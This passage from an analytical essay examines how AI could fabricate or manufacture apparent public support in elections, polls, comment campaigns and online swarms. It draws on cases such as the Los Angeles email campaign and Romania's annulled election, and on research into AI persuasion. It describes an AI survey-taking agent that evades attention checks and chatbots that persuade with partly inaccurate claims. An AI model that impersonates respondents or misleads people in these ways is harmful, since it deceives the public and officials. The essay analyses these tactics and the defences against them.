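A fraud is evidence of control over officials only to the extent that it needed their cooperation. When ten people with the right passwords can carry out the whole fraud, both rulers succeed almost every time, and the commander learns almost nothing from the result. The refusal rates are invented to illustrate this pattern, which doesn't depend much on their exact values.

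Part of Simpser's argument still holds. If everyone can see that the 70% is false and the capital stays quiet, a commander can infer that people either fear the prime minister or don't care what he has done, no matter how few people worked on the count. But the commander has to wait to see whether the capital stays quiet, and the interior minister can use that time. Reuter and Szakonyi (2021) start from the premise that voters value elections and expect them to be free and fair, so the prime minister may also lose some of his real supporters by falsifying the result.

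### What AI could change at each stage

The documented uses of AI in elections come mostly from campaigns. Much of the rest is projection.

Rulers already screen candidates effectively without AI. Incumbents in Tanzania, Côte d'Ivoire and Burundi sidelined opposition leaders before elections in 2025, and as Amakoh points out, a ruler who does this can win without stealing any votes on election day. AI might help a government search tax, court and company records for reasons to disqualify people. Altman (2026) reports in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that Chile's public agencies already run at least 117 algorithmic systems, some of which use AI and some of which help decide which taxpayers to inspect. A government could use similar tools against its opponents. That would probably make more difference in local elections with thousands of candidates than in a presidential race, where the ruler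 already knows which few rivals he wants off the ballot.

Days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake AI-generated recording of a liberal candidate discussing vote-rigging circulated online. In India's 2024 general election, campaigners used AI-generated personas and other synthetic material on a scale that Altman calls unprecedented. He treats both as AI-driven interference, but says only that the Slovak recording may have swayed a very close contest, and he does not estimate how many votes changed in either country. He expects future campaigns to write a different message for each voter. A retired man might get a video about immigration and pensions, and a young environmentalist one about immigration and overpopulation.

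This kind of targeting would ease the electoral dilemma in a way that forgery can't. Like the roads and salary increases in Higashijima's account, it changes how people vote and leaves the count accurate. A ruler without oil money might use it to win a large majority that stands up to inspection.

AI could also make it cheaper to get people to the polls, for example by reducing the number of paid voters who defect. Harvey and Mukherjee cite research on a district election in Taiwan in which at least 45% of the voters whom the ruling Kuomintang had paid chose someone else. At that rate, 100 payments produce at most 55 votes. If better predictions of who would keep the bargain cut defections to 20%, 100 payments would produce 80 votes, and the cost of each vote would fall by about 31%. Nobody has shown that AI can do this, and a secret ballot would limit how much a party could learn about which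 voters had broken the bargain. Votes won this way would be organised rather than fabricated support.

Forged polls could prepare people to believe a false result. In Madagascar in 2001, opinion polls put the challenger, Marc Ravalomanana, ahead of President Didier Ratsiraka by early October, more than two months before the vote. A government that expects to announce an unlikely total would prefer polls that pointed towards it, and AI can now fill in survey answers for people who don't exist. This is a projection, but such a government could plausibly publish a series of forged polls that rise gradually towards the planned result.

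Officials have long altered vote counts. Harvey and Mukherjee cite reports of Russian administrators adding hundreds or thousands of votes at a single polling station. In Mexico in 1988, a suspicious last-minute computer crash appeared to tip the presidential result against the challenger, and as many as 250,000 people marched on the capital's main square. A central office could announce any total it liked, but it would also need thousands of local results that added up to that total and looked normal beside earlier elections. AI could probably produce these local results far more easily than clerks could.

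A forger at the centre still receives the true local results, so he can learn from them in private and publish different ones. In the model by Leventoğlu and colleagues, strong but unpopular rulers do much the same, concealing what they learn from the election and using fraud to stay in office. The forger therefore keeps one of the benefits that Higashijima expects heavy manipulation to destroy, unless he has intimidated voters, because then even the true count is misleading.

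### Plebiscites on demand

A faction that can't be sure of winning an election might prefer a referendum, which lets it choose the question. Altman argues that AI will make such votes cheaper and more frequent, though he is writing mainly about initiatives, which citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures. Initiatives used to require lawyers to draft the text, volunteers to gather signatures and a campaign to persuade voters. He thinks AI can do much of this work and also invent online supporters whose apparent enthusiasm attracts real ones.

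Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where a backer with hidden funding uses AI to do all of this for a law on mass deportation. The measure passes with 58% of the vote and sets off a constitutional crisis. Every ballot is real and officials count them correctly. Altman objects that voters never had a common debate, because each heard a different private argument, and that civil society groups could not keep up. He believes initiatives can relieve political pressure, but only where people deliberate and independent organisations are strong. Otherwise, he fears a "permanent plebiscite", in which leaders keep asking for immediate public verdicts.

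Altman's real examples don't depend on AI. In November 2024, a few weeks after Qatar's emir announced a referendum, 90.6% of voters approved ending elections to the Shura Council. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary organised a non-binding consultation, Voks 2025, in a matter of weeks and used it as popular backing for opposing Ukraine's membership of the EU. Both governments got what they wanted by choosing the question and leaving little time to argue about it, so AI may matter less to this strategy than Altman suggests. It would matter more to a faction like the reformers, who lack a government's usual means of running a campaign.

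The commanders would learn from an honest count of 58% that more than half of those voting marked the ballot that way. They would learn less about whether the same people would defend the prime minister. Someone could vote yes to "Should the country have elections every five years?" because they agree with that schedule, without being willing to defend the prime minister.

### Checking the count

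If fraud happens after officials count the ballots at polling stations, outsiders can catch it with a parallel vote count, an independent tally of polling-station results that they check against the official total. Observers watch the count at a random sample of stations, copy the result before it goes to headquarters and send it to their own organisation.

A fairly small sample is enough. Suppose the country has 10,000 stations of equal size, and the prime minister's share varies between them with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. For a random sample of *n* stations, the standard error of his average share is 20/√*n*. With 400 stations it is one point, so the 95% margin of error is about two points. If his share is 52% in the sample and the commission announces 70%, chance can't explain the gap.

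Because neighbours tend to vote alike, a sample of polling stations contains much less independent information than the same number of ballots drawn at random. At 500 voters per station, 400 stations have 200,000 ballots, and an ordinary polling formula would give a margin of error of about 0.2 points, which is too small. A two-point margin can't settle a very close election, and observers need about four times as many stations to halve it.

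If the commission publishes results for every station, observers can also compare them one by one. A random sample of 60 stations has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one altered result if forgers changed the figures at 5% of stations. An altered result is easier to explain to a commander than a standard error, because he can look at the two sheets of paper side by side.

This method catches forged totals however realistic they look, because it doesn't rely on spotting anything odd in them. But it can't catch fraud that happened before the count. If officials stuffed the boxes or party workers frightened voters away, the observers will accurately record a bad result. They also need access to randomly chosen stations, so their margin of error is meaningless if the police let them into the cities but not the countryside.

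A parallel count therefore forces a forger to go back to rigging the vote at polling stations, which takes thousands of people. In the earlier example, the number who must cooperate rises from ten to 6,000, which makes the rigging evidence of control again. A landslide that matches a well-run parallel count shows that the prime minister had either the votes or a great many obedient officials.

*Election Rigging and How to Fight It* (2006) argues that exposed fraud erodes the legitimacy that authoritarian regimes seek from elections. It also finds that these regimes usually get away with fraud, and that observers did them serious damage in only a few cases. If the prime minister really had 52%, he has lost the legitimacy that a genuine victory would have given him.

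Madagascar shows how much acceptance of a result can depend on who counts the votes. The interior ministry gave the challenger, Ravalomanana, 46.49% and Ratsiraka 40.64%, which meant a second round. Ravalomanana's camp estimated that he had won 53.32%, enough for an outright victory. A recount changed little, and the High Constitutional Court ordered the second round. Mass protests began in January 2002 and brought the country close to civil war, and Ratsiraka went into exile in July. Ravalomanana's figure gave his supporters a specific claim to rally around, but he had an obvious interest in the result, and an officer had no simple way to tell which side's count was more accurate.

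AI makes that problem worse, since a losing faction can use it to produce its own convincing result sheets and publish them beside the real ones. Sheets are more persuasive if rival parties' agents signed them at the polling station and each kept a copy, because a faction that forges a sheet can't put a matching copy in its opponents' files. This is part of why the tally sheets that Venezuela's opposition collected in 2024 were persuasive.

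### Legal cover

An election result can be legally useful even if it convinces nobody that the winner has public support. Recent elections in Guinea and Gabon, both held after coups, are examples. In *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov (2011) found that most successful coups after 1990 led to competitive elections, a change they attributed to international pressure, but the elections in Guinea and Gabon kept the coup leaders in power.

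General Mamady Doumbouya took power in Guinea in 2021 and held a presidential election in December 2025, after repeated delays. Official results gave him more than 86% of the vote. The Supreme Court validated the results on 5 January 2026 and cleared him for a seven-year term. Asiedu (2026), in *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa*, points out that the court checked whether the vote had followed existing legal procedures but did not assess how competitive it was.

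In Gabon, the military removed President Ali Bongo Ondimba in August 2023. Brice Oligui Nguema, who led the transition, appointed loyalists to two-thirds of both houses of parliament and installed all nine members of the Constitutional Court. He then stood for president in April 2025 and won overwhelmingly. His campaign presented the vote as a fresh start under civilian rule, according to Amakoh. The court confirmed the result on 25 April.

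Asiedu argues that these rulings turned men who had seized power by force into constitutional presidents. Such a ruling legally ends the transition, and foreign governments and international organisations that go by formal legality can rely on it. The judges can say they only applied the rules, and an officer who later has to explain himself can say he obeyed the president the country's highest court had recognised.

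This helps the prime minister less than it might seem. Doumbouya and Oligui Nguema already controlled the state when they held their elections and the courts upheld the results, so neither case shows that a court can win over undecided commanders. Asiedu thinks that judges in this position certify results partly to protect themselves, because a ruler who commands the security forces can remove them or bypass their court. In the invented country no faction has that power yet, so the judges, like the commanders, would have to guess who was going to win.

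## Can AI-generated grassroots support pass for public opinion?

Elections take months, and the interior minister's people may run the election commission. The prime minister could try to show public support more quickly through letters, petitions, polls and online posts. Officials in democracies receive such material routinely, so most of the documented cases concern disputes much smaller than a succession, such as whether people in Los Angeles should keep buying gas water heaters.

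### Twenty thousand emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric heat pumps. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. It usually receives a handful of public comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. The board rejected them by 7 votes to 5.

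In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington firm that markets itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the story, says Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who paid for it. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, which opposed the rules.

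Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had already described their work in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Clevinger said the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its own database. When the agency amended the rules halfway through, the campaign had to start again, and the second round produced three times as many emails as the first. Klink said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and that its work "made the ultimate difference". Both men were advertising their services, so their claims are weak evidence that the campaign changed the outcome, but agency insiders also told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote.

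The agency had its own doubts about the emails, and its staff contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it. A campaigner for the Sierra Club, which had supported the rules, later reached four more, who all said they hadn't written, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026).

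Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 letters were forgeries. If everyone who didn't answer had sent a letter, forgeries would make up 3 of the 172, or about 2%. If none of them had, they would make up 170, or about 99%. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. The five probably weren't a random sample, because someone who is angry to find their name on a stranger's letter has more reason to reply. Someone who clicked a button months earlier may also have forgotten doing it.

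Staff also found an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted, and several emails sent from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the agency still couldn't reach a conclusion about the whole batch.

The role of AI is even less certain. Clevinger has denied that CiviClick used it in this campaign, though he confirms that the firm offers AI tools for personalising messages. CiviClick also denies sending any email without the sender's consent. Some accounts still treat the case as an AI forgery. The technology publisher O'Reilly, for example, cites it as a demonstration of fabricated participation. The public evidence suggests only that some letters went out in the names of people who hadn't agreed to them. Nobody outside the campaign knows how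 many, or what software wrote them.

If every letter was genuine, about 4% of the people CiviClick contacted responded, or fewer if some wrote in both rounds. Those people would make up about 0.1% of the district's population. The board saw 20,000 emails where there were normally fewer than ten, which looks like a public uprising. It had no way to see the other 96%, who received the same request and ignored it.

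A much smaller number of letters can also look impressive. Regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area were considering a rule to phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Green's *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (2026) reports that at least 85 of the letters they received came from a software company that uses AI. A business group, the Bay Area Council, had paid the company, and the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the quarter in which it campaigned against the rules. The council did not say what the money was for. The regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. Takemura reports that ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle they had not written the letters. One person could write 85 letters in a week without AI, so the names may have mattered more to the campaign than the text.

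### Letters that officials answer

In experiments, politicians have been answering machine-written letters for years. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner asked students to write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. They used those letters to train GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 American state legislators and compared how often they replied to each kind.

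Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that legislators replied to letters written by GPT-3 almost as often as to human-written ones, with an overall gap of only 2%. The two researchers found no significant difference on gun control, health or education, but legislators answered GPT-3 about 4% less often on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. Some of its letters contained obvious mistakes, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. GPT-3 is very old by 2026 standards, and a current model would be much less likely to write that.

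But an office can answer a letter without believing it. Replying takes a few minutes, and ignoring a real voter could do more harm than answering a piece of software, so high reply rates partly reflect caution. Each legislator also got only about five emails, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted to thousands of letters demanding the same thing, or whether any letter changed a vote.

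Replying can even expose the fraud. In North Carolina, CiviClick helped produce mass emails supporting a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners wrote back to people they took to be their constituents, who said they had sent nothing and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. The prime minister's staff would run the same risk if they put real villagers' names on their letters. Inventing the villagers would avoid that risk, but a suspicious commander could then send someone to look for them.

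Kreps and Kriner suggested that legislators rely less on the volume of mail and more on town meetings and opinion polls. AI has since made polls less reliable too.

### Polls with invented respondents

Many pollsters recruit volunteers online and pay them a small sum for each survey. They screen out careless or automated answers with attention checks, such as a question that tells the respondent to pick a particular option. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) describes an AI agent that the political scientist Sean Westwood built to take these surveys. The agent adopted a demographic profile, remembered its earlier answers and kept later ones consistent. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks, and each completed survey cost about five cents.

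Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election. So few were needed because the race was close. In a poll of 1,000 people that splits 505 to 495, the leader is ahead by ten respondents, so adding eleven false responses for the other side reverses the result.

Larger changes need many more. Suppose an honest poll of 1,000 people in the invented country would find 40% in favour of reform. A forger who adds *k* false supporters produces a reported share of

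(400 + *k*) / (1,000 + *k*).

The forger needs 201 false supporters, or about a sixth of the enlarged sample, to produce a bare majority. Producing a 70% result takes 1,000, or half the sample. That would still cost only $50 at five cents each, but a pollster is much more likely to notice when half of the respondents are new and agree with one another.

False respondents are more dangerous than a friendly pollster paid to make up a number, because they can corrupt an honest poll. The prime minister could buy such a number without AI, but the commanders would expect that and ignore it. A respected pollster deceived by false respondents would publish the result in good faith and could sincerely assure any commander who telephoned that nobody had interfered with it. Westwood showed that this is possible but did not find that anyone had done it in those seven polls. The method threatens online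 surveys much more than interviews at people's homes, which an army with staff in every province could carry out if its commanders wanted to know what the public thought.

### Swarms and borrowed voices

An AI swarm would be useful to a faction because most commanders would probably see what people were posting online long before they paid for a survey. Few people discuss politics in public, so the swarm wouldn't have to be large. Suppose 100 people in a town of 50,000 post about the reforms on a local forum, 30 in favour and 70 against. If 200 AI personas join in to support the reforms, 230 of the 300 voices, or 77%, are now in favour, though the town's opinion hasn't changed. People who post about politics differ from people who don't, so observers who mistake an online consensus for national opinion would go wrong even without fakes, but a swarm lets a faction choose which side they overestimate.

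As of October 2026, there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. That is only partly reassuring, because a swarm that worked well would leave little evidence. Publicly known cases are more modest, such as an AI-generated supporter in Brazil's 2026 election campaign. A single character like that can give a campaign a sympathetic face, but it would not convince diplomats that a majority supports the campaign.

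A faction can also have real people post machine-written text. Jonas Kunst and colleagues call this "cyborg propaganda" in their 2026 paper *How cyborg propaganda reshapes collective action*. Organisers run an app for their supporters. AI tools follow the public debate, help choose what the campaign promotes and write a different post for each supporter. The supporters publish these posts from their own accounts, and the organisers use the public reaction to plan the next round. Every account belongs to a real person, so rules against bots don't clearly apply.

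CiviClick describes its ordinary business in similar terms. The firm says people on its platform answer questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and AI turns the answers into a personal email. It also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign.

An official who reads such a letter can infer, at best, that its sender exists and was willing to click. From an old form letter, he could also infer that somebody had organised the campaign. In 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for views on internet regulation, only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of them. The copying was easy to see, but if AI had reworded each comment, the same campaigns might have looked like millions of people who had each thought about the subject. Clevinger credits part of his success in Los Angeles to sending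 individual messages where other platforms send form letters.

There is a decent case for this technology. Many people have real opinions about gas heaters but don't know how to write to a regulator, and software that helps them could make public comment less dominated by lobbyists. But it also hides who organised the campaign. People who sign a petition are openly joining someone else's campaign, while a machine-written letter makes it look as if they decided to write on their own.

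### What exposure changes

The Los Angeles campaign was exposed eight months after the vote. The board had sent the rules back to a committee, and by March 2026 it had announced no date for reconsidering them. That month, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), but no formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote. With or without an investigation, the campaign's clients had the outcome they wanted, which would encourage a faction that needed its faked support to be believed for only a week.

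Romania reacted much faster. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider whom most polls had put in single figures, came first in the opening round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024, with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president released intelligence documents describing a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok, with paid influencers and about 25,000 accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. On 6 December the court annulled the whole election, two days before the second round and after Romanians abroad had started voting in it.

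About two million real people had voted for Georgescu. The authorities barred him from the new election in May 2025. George Simion, a nationalist who had allied himself with Georgescu, won its first round with 41% but lost the second to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Anger at the annulment may have increased Simion's vote, so his 41% doesn't show how much of Georgescu's support was independent of TikTok. But a large part of that support clearly lasted after the accounts promoting Georgescu were exposed.

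It was also hard to establish who had run the campaign. The intelligence documents suggested that a foreign state was responsible. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop then reported that the National Liberal Party, which was in government, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up promoting Georgescu. If evidence of fake support can cancel a real vote, a faction in a divided regime that expects to lose has a reason to find such evidence or plant it. An interior minister, for example, could run a clumsy swarm of fake accounts in favour of the prime minister and then expose it.

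He might not need to go that far, since he could claim that the prime minister's genuine supporters are fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested a similar tactic in *The Liar's Dividend*, published in 2025. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they showed people reports of real political scandals along with hypothetical responses from the politicians. Politicians kept more support by calling a true story false than by apologising or saying nothing. These false denials worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video.

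The experiments concerned scandals, so applying them to crowds and petitions takes some guesswork. If the pattern holds, the minister would find it easy to dismiss two million signatures and harder to dismiss footage of a full square. But convincing AI video has become much more common since the experiments, so footage may well be easier to dismiss now. The respondents were also ordinary citizens with no way of checking, whereas a commander can send a lieutenant to look at the square.

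Fake support from any faction makes real supporters less credible. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club adviser, argues in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that every batch of AI comments makes all comments less believable, and that the checks agencies add in response will discourage real people from taking part.

### Checking who is real

Public support is easier to forge when nobody checks who is commenting. American federal agencies don't have to verify who sends them comments, as O'Reilly points out, although in 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require agencies to confirm that each electronic comment comes from a person. New Mexico's environment department changed its comment portal in August 2026 after reports of fraudulent messages supporting a data centre's air permits, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department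 updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that governments which use AI to collect and summarise public views need some way to verify them, because the case for using AI this way fails if the views are fabricated.

California has gone further with a law that the governor approved on 30 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. It also excludes AI systems from the definition of a member of the public in several open-government laws, and lets agencies use a verification tool to detect AI.

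The law might not have covered the Los Angeles campaign. If CiviClick really used no AI, the new ban would not apply even to a letter forged in someone's name, though other laws might. The law also lets people use AI to write their own letters, as long as they don't send an implausible number. That probably protects most cyborg propaganda, because each participant sends only a few messages. Detection tools don't help much with either problem. They can suggest that a machine wrote a letter, but the agency needs to know whether the named sender agreed to it. According to a California Assembly analysis, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill because they thought it would hinder participation without doing much about fraud.

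An agency could ask a sample of the named senders whether they sent the letters, much as election observers check a sample of polling stations. If 10% of the letters were forgeries and the agency heard from 30 randomly chosen senders, it would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding at least one forgery. But at the reply rate in Los Angeles, the agency would have to contact about 1,000 people to hear from 30, and those 30 might not be typical.

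Proof of personhood is a more ambitious approach, which shows that each account belongs to a different person without necessarily revealing who. *Personhood credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler and colleagues, describes one version. A trusted body, such as a government office, gives each person one digital credential. Cryptography lets the holder prove to a website that they have a valid credential without giving their name, and stops the website and the issuer from tracking them across services. If a petition site accepted only one signature per credential, invented personas without credentials could not add signatures.

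This would stop most fabricated support, but not organised support. A civil servant who signs because a manager is watching has a valid credential, and so does a volunteer who posts whatever the app has written.

Identity checks also carry risks, which are greater for some people than others. Engagement specialist Kelly Hickler worries that people will stay away if they fear a data leak, Planning Magazine reports. She prefers light checks, such as asking for a postcode. A leak in a democracy may cause nothing worse than embarrassment or unwanted mail, but in the invented country, anyone who signs in favour of reform gives the security faction their name and address.

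Suppose the country has ten million adults, of whom six million favour reform and four million oppose it. If the petition is anonymous, 20% of each group would sign, which gives 1.2 million signatures for reform and 800,000 against. If signers must give their names, opponents of reform have nothing to fear, so 800,000 of them still sign. But if only 2% of the reformers dare to sign, reform gets just 120,000 signatures. The petition would then make the majority look like a small minority, even though every signature is genuine.

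Anonymous credentials could in principle prevent AI-generated support from passing for public opinion. But someone has to issue them, and in many countries that would probably be the interior ministry. The minister could deny credentials to opposition districts, or issue a million to people who don't exist.

### Fooled, or looking for an excuse

All these checks depend on officials wanting to know whether support is real. The board members in Los Angeles had plenty of reasons besides the emails to vote against the rules. Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed them, by Klink's count. In the weeks before the vote, a federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of those who opposed the rules talked about the cost. According to Legal Planet's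 *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026), people also knew at the time that somebody was coordinating the campaign.

Perhaps, then, the emails did not fool the people making the decisions. The FCC's 2017 consultation fits that view well. About 18 million of the comments were fake. One student sent about seven million in favour of the existing net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. An organised campaign sent more than eight million against the rules. The commission's chairman had already proposed to repeal them, and in December 2017 the commissioners did so by 3 votes to 2. Honest comments would very probably not have changed the result.

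The vote in Los Angeles was closer. One changed vote would have produced a tie, and two would have passed the rules. The emails could have changed the outcome by misleading one or two hesitant members about what their voters wanted. The best evidence that this happened is Klink's claim and the impressions of agency insiders, which is suggestive but far from proof.

An excuse can change a decision too, even if it fools nobody. Suppose a board member would gain 2 from rejecting the rules, perhaps in goodwill from local businesses, but would suffer blame worth 3 if he seemed to be defying the public. Without the emails, he would lose 1 by rejecting the rules, so he votes for them. If he can point to 20,000 emails opposing the rules, he takes the blame only if someone exposes the emails as fake. If he puts the chance of that at one in three, the expected blame falls to 1. He would then gain 1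 by rejecting the rules, so he votes against them even though he believes the emails are fake. A lobbyist therefore doesn't need to care whether officials believe the emails or only want an excuse, provided they are already close to changing their votes.

An excuse is less useful to the five commanders than to a board member, who answers to voters and reporters. A commander who joins the reformers answers mainly to whoever wins. If the reformers win, he hardly needs an excuse. If the interior minister wins, the minister won't spare him for having believed some letters, especially letters the minister calls fake. The excuse would help mainly with people whose opinion matters whichever side wins, such as his own soldiers or a foreign government, and only if they found the letters believable.

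## If AI persuades people one by one, is their support real?

A commander can expose an invented villager by sending someone to look for him, but he can't use that method to detect that a real villager sincerely wants elections because a chatbot persuaded him. That villager will tell an honest pollster he wants elections, sign a verified petition in his own name and cast a valid ballot that a parallel vote count will include. It is less clear whether AI can change enough minds, for long enough, to affect a struggle for power, or whether a faction can claim a mandate from people whose opinions it produced.

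### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 UK adults who discussed politics by text with one of 19 AI models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. People moved about 8 points further than a control group when the model was told only to be persuasive, and nearly 11 points further when it was told to use facts and evidence. Many may only have gone from strong to mild opposition, so a 10-point average shift doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

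Views about well-known candidates are harder to shift. In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which chatbots argued for candidates in national elections. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles took part. A bot arguing for the candidate people liked less moved Americans by about two to four points out of 100, and Canadians and Poles by about ten. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles said they had changed how they intended to vote.

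The largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Many of them may not have had a settled view, and the same could be true of people in the invented country if nobody has ever asked them whether they want elections.

By 2026 AI was beating skilled humans at one-on-one persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched 6,923 people with human or AI persuaders in live text chats. The human persuaders included canvassers from a UK fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second attempt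 after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the two studies with debaters) | 13.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with various groups of humans.

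Most of the persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month. When the 2026 team went back to 2,782 participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The share of the effect that lasted was at least as large for AI as for humans, so there is no sign that opinions formed by talking to a machine fade unusually fast. But because they do fade, AI persuasion is much more useful to a faction that needs a majority on one particular day than to one that needs it for years.

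### Facts, conversation and personal data

Personalisation added little to the AI's persuasiveness in the 2025 experiment, despite the common fear that AI will use personal data to find the argument that works on each individual. The experiment tested several methods, such as giving the model a person's opening views and the reasons behind them, or training it on data that included people's age, ideology and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one.

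Conversation added more than personalisation. People who talked with GPT-4o moved their views 41% further than people who read a 200-word message it had written, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from either customised or interactive messages in two American studies. The studies agree that personalisation does little, but disagree about conversation. The UK experiment was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about three points, which is a reason to give it more weight.

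The best predictor of success was the number of checkable factual claims. Against the debaters, AI made about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

These claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. But in the 2025 experiment, telling a model to make up evidence did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, told Science News that a model that has to produce enough facts eventually runs out of good ones. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims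 were inaccurate.

This helps the reformers. The interior minister probably has the country's best files on individual citizens, but those files would add very little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. The prime minister could use the same well-stocked chatbot on everyone.

### When people can ignore the chatbot

The British researchers paid people to take part, whereas somebody who gets an unwanted political message at home can close it. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

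Suppose four million of the country's ten million adults favour reform and six million oppose it. The reformers need another million supporters to reach half. If AI converts 48% of the opponents it talks to, it needs to have full conversations with about 2.1 million of them, or 35%. If only 5% of opponents are willing to have one, 144,000 people change sides and support rises from 40% to a little over 41%. These figures overstate AI's effect, since some people would have changed their answer without any persuasion.

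Conversations in the contest with the debaters typically lasted 14 minutes. At that length, about 240 people working full time could hold 2.1 million conversations in a year, and a government could easily hire 240 people. But it lacks two million opponents who are willing to listen, and it isn't obvious that AI would help find them.

The exception is a popular chatbot that people already use for other things, because a faction that controlled it would not have to find an audience. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, told Science News that someone could ask about dinner and get an answer that mentions a politician's favourite dish. Such small hints may persuade people much less than a long argument, however.

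### When both sides have AI

Lin's chatbots moved people towards whichever candidate they argued for. If both factions used equally good models and reached the same people, the two effects would probably mostly cancel out. If one faction reached more people, it would have the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies behind the models could gain power over both sides by deciding which positions a model will argue for. A prime minister who relied on a foreign company's model could lose his campaign if the company changed its rules.

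The interior minister may not need a chatbot of his own. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. The minister could therefore tell everyone that the new assistant is biased towards the prime minister. Telling them only that it is an AI would probably do less, since earlier research cited in the 2026 contest paper did not find that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive.

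### From opinions to actions

Changing a survey answer takes no effort, so the commanders would want to know whether people persuaded by AI also act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. In two studies with 14,779 participants in total, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

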